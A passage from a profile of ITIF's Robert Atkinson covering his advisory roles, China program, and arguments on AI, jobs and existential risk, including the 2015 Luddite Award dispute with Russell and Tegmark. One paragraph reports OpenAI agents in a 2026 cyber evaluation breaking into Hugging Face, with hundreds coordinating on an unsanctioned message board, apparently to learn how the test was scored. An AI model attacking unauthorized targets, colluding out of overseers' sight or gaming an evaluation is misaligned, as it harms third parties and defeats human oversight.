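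Congress rejected the main advice. The highway laws of 2012, 2015 and 2021 left the fuel tax unchanged and covered the shortfall largely from general revenue. But the 2015 law paid for states to test mileage charges, and the 2021 law called for a national pilot. Atkinson has kept pursuing the idea, and in June 2025 ITIF held a discussion on starting mileage charges with commercial trucks.

The China experts' group had fewer clear results. It brought together specialists from both countries to support the US-China Innovation Dialogue, which the White House science office and China's science ministry began in 2010. A central dispute was over the Chinese purchasing catalogues that Atkinson later criticized as innovation mercantilism. In 2011 China promised to separate its innovation policy from government purchasing and to eliminate the catalogues. Senior American officials and business groups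 had also pressed for this, so it is hard to tell whether the experts made any difference. Atkinson remained concerned about China, and in September 2026 he wrote that the West had "held the ladder" for a country now trying to kick its competitors off the summit.

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence grew out of discussions in the G7 group of rich democracies and began in June 2020 with 15 members, including India, South Korea and the European Union. Its experts worked in groups on responsible AI, data governance, jobs, and innovation and commercial use. They produced nonbinding reports and practical guides. The Trump administration held back at first because it feared heavy regulation, then joined partly to offer an alternative to China's approach. Atkinson's views fitted that position well, but the reports were collective work and are poor evidence of what he contributed. In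 2024 the partnership merged with the AI program of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

His biographies also list many looser affiliations. He belongs to the Polaris Council, a group of outside experts who advise the technology assessment team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. That team does some of the work OTA used to do. The Export-Import Bank's biography, *Dr. Robert Atkinson*, mentions the council and a British advisory group on regional innovation. He also sits on a Canadian panel that assesses the country's science and technology, and is a nonresident fellow at the Brookings Institution. His Bruegel biography lists a board or advisory role at NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, but his current ITIF biography does not.

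He may have influenced legislation more through ITIF than through any of these bodies. In 2019 he and two Brookings researchers, Mark Muro and Jacob Whiton, proposed concentrating federal research money and other support on eight to ten metropolitan areas away from the established technology centers. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 created a program of regional technology hubs, and ITIF says Congress based it on an ITIF proposal. The idea also follows from Atkinson's finding at OTA that technology alone would not spread prosperity to weaker places. ITIF often describes its other listed successes only as policies "reflecting" or "mirroring" its advice, which shows similarity but not causation.

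### Succession and the China program

In September 2025 ITIF announced that Atkinson would retire as president at the end of April 2026. The board had unanimously chosen Castro to succeed him, and ITIF confirmed that Castro took over on May 4, 2026. Two of Atkinson's longtime collaborators stayed in senior posts: Randolph Court, who wrote *The New Economy Index* with him in 1998, and Stephen Ezell, who co-wrote *Innovation Economics*.

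Atkinson stayed at ITIF as a senior fellow after he stopped running it. He has concentrated on a series called *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War*, which argues that China is trying to take over the industries on which American prosperity and security depend. Part 7, in September 2026, called for a fundamental change in regulation. Part 8, in October, said that the government could not analyze industries well enough or coordinate a strategy for them. In part 9, on November 9, he urged politicians to adopt "national economic power capitalism," which develops the national developmentalism that he and Lind proposed in 2019.

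ITIF presented these arguments at its *National Economic Power Conference* (2026), a day-long meeting in Washington on November 17. It followed 18 months of research, supported by the Smith Richardson Foundation. Atkinson opened the conference and moderated a session on the War Department's role with Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary responsible for the defense industrial base. He also discussed the early Cold War with the political scientist Aaron Friedberg, who spoke about how the United States had mobilized without becoming a "garrison state."

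ITIF's main institutional proposal was a National Advanced Industry and Technology Agency, a partly public body modeled on the Export-Import Bank but more flexible. It resembles the National Innovation Corporation that Atkinson had proposed years earlier, and it raises the same doubt about whether companies seeking subsidies would direct the money well. ITIF thought neither free trade nor tariffs on every country would work, so it also wanted allies to coordinate research, trade controls and commercial intelligence.

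The program treats China's rise as an "existential threat to U.S. technological leadership, power, and security." As evidence, ITIF pointed out that China is already the largest producer of computers, electronics and motor vehicles. Those are serious strengths, but production figures alone do not show who owns the technology or earns the profits, and they cannot settle the older dispute over whether one country's gain in an industry must be another's loss.

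The campaign is hard to explain as a service to donors, because Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm all have important business in China, and tighter trade controls could reduce their sales or raise their costs. Atkinson also does not simply promote whichever technology attracts the most investment. In October 2026 he argued that the boom in chips and data centers had not revived American manufacturing. Three days after the conference, he published an article complaining that Washington was so preoccupied with AI that it neglected other advanced industries.

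## How did AI enter his agenda, and what does he say about it?

Atkinson came to AI through his work on technology and jobs. In 1998 he used the history of farming to answer the fear that technology destroys work. When robots became a popular worry in the early 2010s, he gave much the same answer in *Are Robots Taking Our Jobs, or Making Them?* (2013), written with his ITIF colleague Ben Miller.

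Atkinson then turned to census data. *False Alarmism* (2017), which he wrote with John Wu, also of ITIF, estimates how many jobs technology added or removed in American occupations from 1850 to 2015. They decided case by case whether technology explained a change. Their examples, as Futurism reported, include car repairers, who multiplied after Ford introduced the Model T, and household workers, who became fewer after the washing machine arrived. Atkinson and Wu found that the mix of occupations had changed over the previous twenty years at only 38 percent of its rate between 1950 and 2000. From 2010 to 2015, technology directly created about six jobs for every ten it eliminated, a better ratio than in any period since the 1950s. Employment still held up because people spent their higher incomes on other things.

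Atkinson and Wu admitted that their way of assigning causes was "clearly a judgement call and subject to errors." Counts of occupations also miss changes in pay and in the work people do under the same job title. The slow change up to 2015 is good evidence that robots were not then transforming the labor market. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because few employers had begun to use it and because the machines of those 165 years each took over some human abilities but left people many others they could be paid to use.

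Atkinson made the case more combatively in a talk in Brussels, which he adapted into the essay *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics, and the Future of Work* (Atkinson 2017). He opened with a run of alarming forecasts, then revealed that he was joking and that several of them were decades old. Marvin Minsky of MIT had predicted in 1970 that a machine would match an average person's general intelligence within three to eight years. Atkinson also argued that if a new industrial revolution were under way, both productivity growth and layoffs should be rising. But American productivity had grown by 1.2 percent a year since 2008, half its earlier rate, and a worker's risk of losing a job to a shutdown or downsizing was at its lowest in two decades. These figures were strong evidence against the claim that the upheaval had already begun, but not against forecasts that it would come later.

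His main target was a study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who had estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They scored 702 occupations using government data on what each job requires, such as dexterity. Atkinson objected that this method rated fashion models, barbers and carpet installers as high risk. ITIF reviewed the same occupations by hand and estimated that at most about 10 percent of jobs were at risk. Its figure also depends on judgment, but economists working for the OECD had reached a similar one, 9 percent, by looking at the tasks that individual workers do. Both estimates concern technology people could foresee in the mid-2010s.

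He has changed the argument little since. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?*, an essay for a magazine symposium, Atkinson (2026) accused "AI job-doomers" of the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. He also saw no reason to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost anything a person can, "anytime soon, if ever." AI can draft legal briefs, he wrote, but it cannot look after toddlers, arrest criminals or replace priests and plumbers.

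Atkinson presents these as separate arguments, and in 2016 he wrote that there would be ample work even if AI were more capable. But as in the farming example, new spending creates jobs only where the work still needs people, so job creation depends heavily on what AI can do. Some customers will always prefer a human, which may preserve a good deal of work, but pointing out the lump-of-labor fallacy cannot show how much work or at what wages.

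Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. According to ITIF's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025), Atkinson replied that this would equal only about six weeks of normal labor-market turnover. This comparison has a similar weakness, because turnover usually means that people move to similar jobs or that someone else fills the vacancy, while a graduate whose whole line of entry-level work has disappeared has a harder problem.

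### The Luddite Award

A separate dispute, over whether AI could cause human extinction, began at a panel ITIF held on June 30, 2015, called *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had recently voiced concern about the danger. The speakers included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI from causing a catastrophe.

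Russell worried that it is hard to specify what goals a powerful machine should pursue, because people disagree about values, and he thought the research had to be done before the threat arrived. In FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, Soares complained that researchers spent billions of dollars a year on making machines more capable and very little time on making them conform to human goals. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon doubted that anyone would soon combine all the abilities such a machine would need. The panelists guessed that superhuman AI might arrive in anywhere from 5 to 150 years.

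According to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, Atkinson agreed that work on building in safety precautions should start now, but said that dwelling on "doomsday scenarios" could dry up research money or provoke a backlash. FedScoop reported that he also accused some of the panelists of Luddism, although Soares had said that nobody was asking researchers to stop.

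On December 21, ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse for its annual Luddite Award, which it named after the English workers who smashed textile machines in the early nineteenth century. The nine other nominees included campaigners for a ban on "killer robots," opponents of genetically modified food, and states that had restricted automatic license plate readers. ITIF argued that such people turn the public against innovation, and that a society that will not take risks will stagnate.

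Russell replied three days later with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015) treated Atkinson as the report's author. They pointed out that thousands of AI researchers had signed open letters supporting work on beneficial AI, and that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had both thought superhuman machines could be a problem. They argued that if such people were Luddites, the word had lost its meaning. On weapons, they observed that bans on biological and chemical arms had not held back biology or chemistry.

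Russell and Tegmark also disputed his reasons for dismissing long-term safety research. By their account, the report called such work unnecessary and said it should not be debatable that superhuman AI was "a long, long way off." They replied that surveys showed researchers disagreed widely about the date, and that even if it was distant, the hardest questions might take decades to answer. They thought neglecting this research was the more likely threat to progress, because an accident could destroy public confidence in AI.

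On January 19, 2016, ITIF announced that AI alarmists had won its Luddite Award with 27 percent of a public vote. Atkinson was now more careful about the people involved. In the announcement, he asked rhetorically whether Musk and Hawking were Luddites and answered, "No, of course not." He acknowledged that few people invested as much in AI research as Musk, including research on safety, but said that talk of "summoning the demon" took the field "two steps back."

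The retreat did not satisfy everyone. *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a blog post for the computing society magazine ACM Ubiquity, compared the prize to the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire had used to mock government spending and, often, scientific research. Its author shared ITIF's impatience with baseless fears about vaccines and genetically modified crops, but thought the honest response was to show where a fear is mistaken.

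In June 2015 Atkinson supported safety research but disliked frightening talk about AI, a position he has returned to since. The two views are consistent, but the position is difficult to follow in practice because few people will pay for research into a danger that nobody has described to them. Musk had put $10 million into safety research because the danger worried him. If Russell and Tegmark described the December report correctly, it also went further than Atkinson had in June, because it called safety research unnecessary and he had said the work should start now.

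His prediction that fear would reduce funding for AI has held up poorly. Russell and Tegmark noted that AI had attracted more investment than ever in the two years since the debate heated up, including a billion dollars for the newly founded OpenAI, much of it from Musk. Concern about the technology had helped attract that money. His warning that fear would eventually turn the public against AI looks more accurate today.

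### Tools, myths and precaution

Atkinson set out his full answer that summer. Atkinson (2016), in *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths About the Future*, took on five claims about AI:

| Claim | His reply |
|---|---|
| AI will destroy most jobs | It will raise productivity modestly and leave the number of jobs unchanged |
| AI will make people stupid | Some skills will fade, as horse riding did, but people will make better decisions |
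| AI will destroy privacy | Laws on data apply whether or not a machine does the analysis |
| AI will enable bias and abuse | Biased results come from human instructions or data, and people are usually more biased |
| AI may exterminate humanity | Machines are nowhere near human intelligence, and people would stay in control of any that reached it |

Atkinson's 2016 reply on privacy looks weaker now. He relied then on existing law to protect people, but by 2026 he wanted Congress to reform "restrictive data privacy laws" so that AI developers could use more data on health, education and other subjects.

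On extinction, he wrote that we would be lucky if machines became smart enough "to make us a sandwich." He argued that computer chips were improving more slowly and that AI had made only modest progress outside deep learning, the method of training large networks of simple units on data. He considered minds and machines "completely different systems," so even great advances in computing were unlikely to produce human imagination or adaptability. He also argued that people would never build human-level machines unless the machines were "largely safe," as with other products.

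The technical forecast proved wrong, since deep learning did not need help from the rest of the field. By April 2026 members of Congress were worrying about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had restricted to selected customers because it was so good at getting past cybersecurity. The difference between minds and machines also matters less than Atkinson assumed, because a machine's abilities can make it dangerous whether or not it thinks like a person.

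His claim about the market is the most interesting of the three, since companies have strong reasons to avoid selling products that hurt their customers. But a company can misjudge its own product, and it may not suffer the consequences if the harm falls on other people. Competition can also push it to release a system before it understands the risks, and Atkinson himself describes AI as a race.

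He was less careful with his opponents' arguments. In *5 Myths About The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, a shorter version published in HuffPost, he quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "a Disneyland without children", which describes a rich future economy in which competition has left no conscious beings to enjoy the wealth. Atkinson instead explained it as a scenario in which the AI would first kill everyone. He also argued against the idea of machines that "decide they are better off without us." Russell had told him the year before that the difficulty was giving machines the right goals. A machine can pursue a badly chosen goal without making any such decision.

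The same report contains his best-known line about AI, that AI systems are "no different than shovels or tractors" because they are tools in the service of humans. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, counted the break-in among the reasons for the public's grim mood. The evaluator METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the evaluation was scored. People had built these agents and given them a task, but the agents, unlike shovels, chose a target that their owner had not authorized.

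Atkinson wanted governments to regulate AI as a tool and to follow an "innovation principle" instead of the precautionary principle, which says a technology should be restricted until it is shown to be safe. He thought they should assume that AI will be good on the whole and deal with risks "if and when they arise." He argued that AI would cause some errors but prevent many others, so a regulator who looks only at the errors it causes will hold back something beneficial. Delay, he said, would also slow income growth and medical progress. He still saw a role for government, and asked for more public research on making AI safer and more transparent.

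For most technologies this is sensible advice. Cars killed people, and governments responded with seat belts and speed limits while people kept driving. It works because society survives its early mistakes and learns from them. At the 2015 panel, Russell had compared AI to climate change and nuclear weapons, where the damage can become irreversible before anyone corrects it.

Atkinson and people who fear that AI could cause extinction disagree about whether to slow it down. Suppose that slowing AI down costs C in lost growth and reduces the probability of a catastrophe by d. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of L, slowing down is worthwhile when d × L is greater than C. Atkinson has spent his career explaining why C is large. People who fear extinction think L is so large that even a small d justifies slowing down. He can answer that d is practically zero, or that it is negative because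 a more reckless country would take the lead. Either answer is a judgment about AI in particular that doesn't follow from a general preference for innovation.

In 2024 Atkinson extended the format of the 2016 report to a book, *Technology Fears and Scapegoats*, which argues against forty "myths" about privacy, jobs, AI and the innovation economy. He wrote it with the technology writer David Moschella, who had commented on the earlier report. They grouped AI with social media and automation, treating fear of it as another case of a familiar public reaction. This comparison is useful when a fear repeats an old mistake, but each fear still has to be checked separately.

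### What he has said in 2026

By this year, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning that their own technology posed an existential threat. Barrett, who has little sympathy for AI companies, advised readers to treat such warnings as misdirection. Atkinson complains that people believe them, and wrote that if AI leaders "keep scaring the pants off of people," the public will demand that everything slow down.

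In *Are We in the Middle of an AI Boom or Bubble?*, a February 2026 essay for The Ripon Forum, Atkinson placed AI on the research firm Gartner's "hype cycle," in which expectations for a new technology rise too high, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment," and then recover to a level that reflects its real uses. He thought AI was entering the trough, and cited an MIT study in which most companies using it were not getting the results they wanted. He expected "a few hiccups now, followed by robust, sustained growth," as had happened with the Internet. He also argued that, in a change from the past, people now exaggerated harms more than benefits. ITIF calls this the "tech panic cycle."

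Atkinson advised Congress first to "do no harm," by which he meant avoiding European-style taxes and regulation. He also wanted it to make data centers easier to build, increase data sharing, resist foreign governments that target American AI companies, and improve help for workers who lose their jobs. The hype cycle is a loose guide to any of this, because it fits the technologies that recovered but doesn't predict when, or how far, a given technology will recover. Atkinson wrote that the investors who lost money in the dot-com crash were "not wrong; just too early." He has not made the same allowance for the AI researchers whose old predictions he mocked in 2017.

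On April 16 he spoke at a House Oversight roundtable on AI and American power. In *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power*, Atkinson (2026) called AI a general-purpose technology, one that is useful across the whole economy, as electricity is. He said that if AI raised productivity growth by one percentage point a year, the economy would be 22 percent larger by 2045 and annual deficits $640 billion smaller. The 22 percent is one point compounded over twenty years, so the projection depends on whether AI raises growth by that much. It is also more optimistic than the modest boost he predicted in 2016. By the test he proposed in Brussels, a revolution on that scale should bring more layoffs as well as more output.

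The rest of his comments concerned public opinion and China. Two-thirds of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 42 percent expected it to bring more drawbacks than benefits, while 88 percent of people in China expected more benefits than drawbacks. "I firmly believe China is right about that," Atkinson said. He reported that American developers had produced 50 notable models in 2025, compared with China's 30, but that China led in research publications and citations. He warned that a Chinese victory in AI would give Beijing economic leverage over the United States and probably better weapons.

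Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked the panel whether the country might be engineering its own destruction. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, reports that Atkinson replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He added that the federal government should "seriously fund AI safety research," because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work." He had said much the same alongside Russell and Soares eleven years earlier. His point about how little we know is hard to reconcile with his comparison of AI to shovels and tractors, since engineers understand how those work.

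He has kept arguing the point in public. On October 3, at George Washington University, he spoke against the motion "This House believes the risks of artificial intelligence outweigh its benefits," as announced in ITIF's *Debate* (2026). Five days later he published an essay against "techno-doom panics." In November he complained that AI was crowding other advanced industries out of Washington's attention. That complaint came from the same view, that AI is one general-purpose technology among several. If he is right, a government that neglects machine tools and drugs for the sake of AI is making a mistake. Washington's preoccupation is much easier to defend if AI will soon do most of the work in those industries too.
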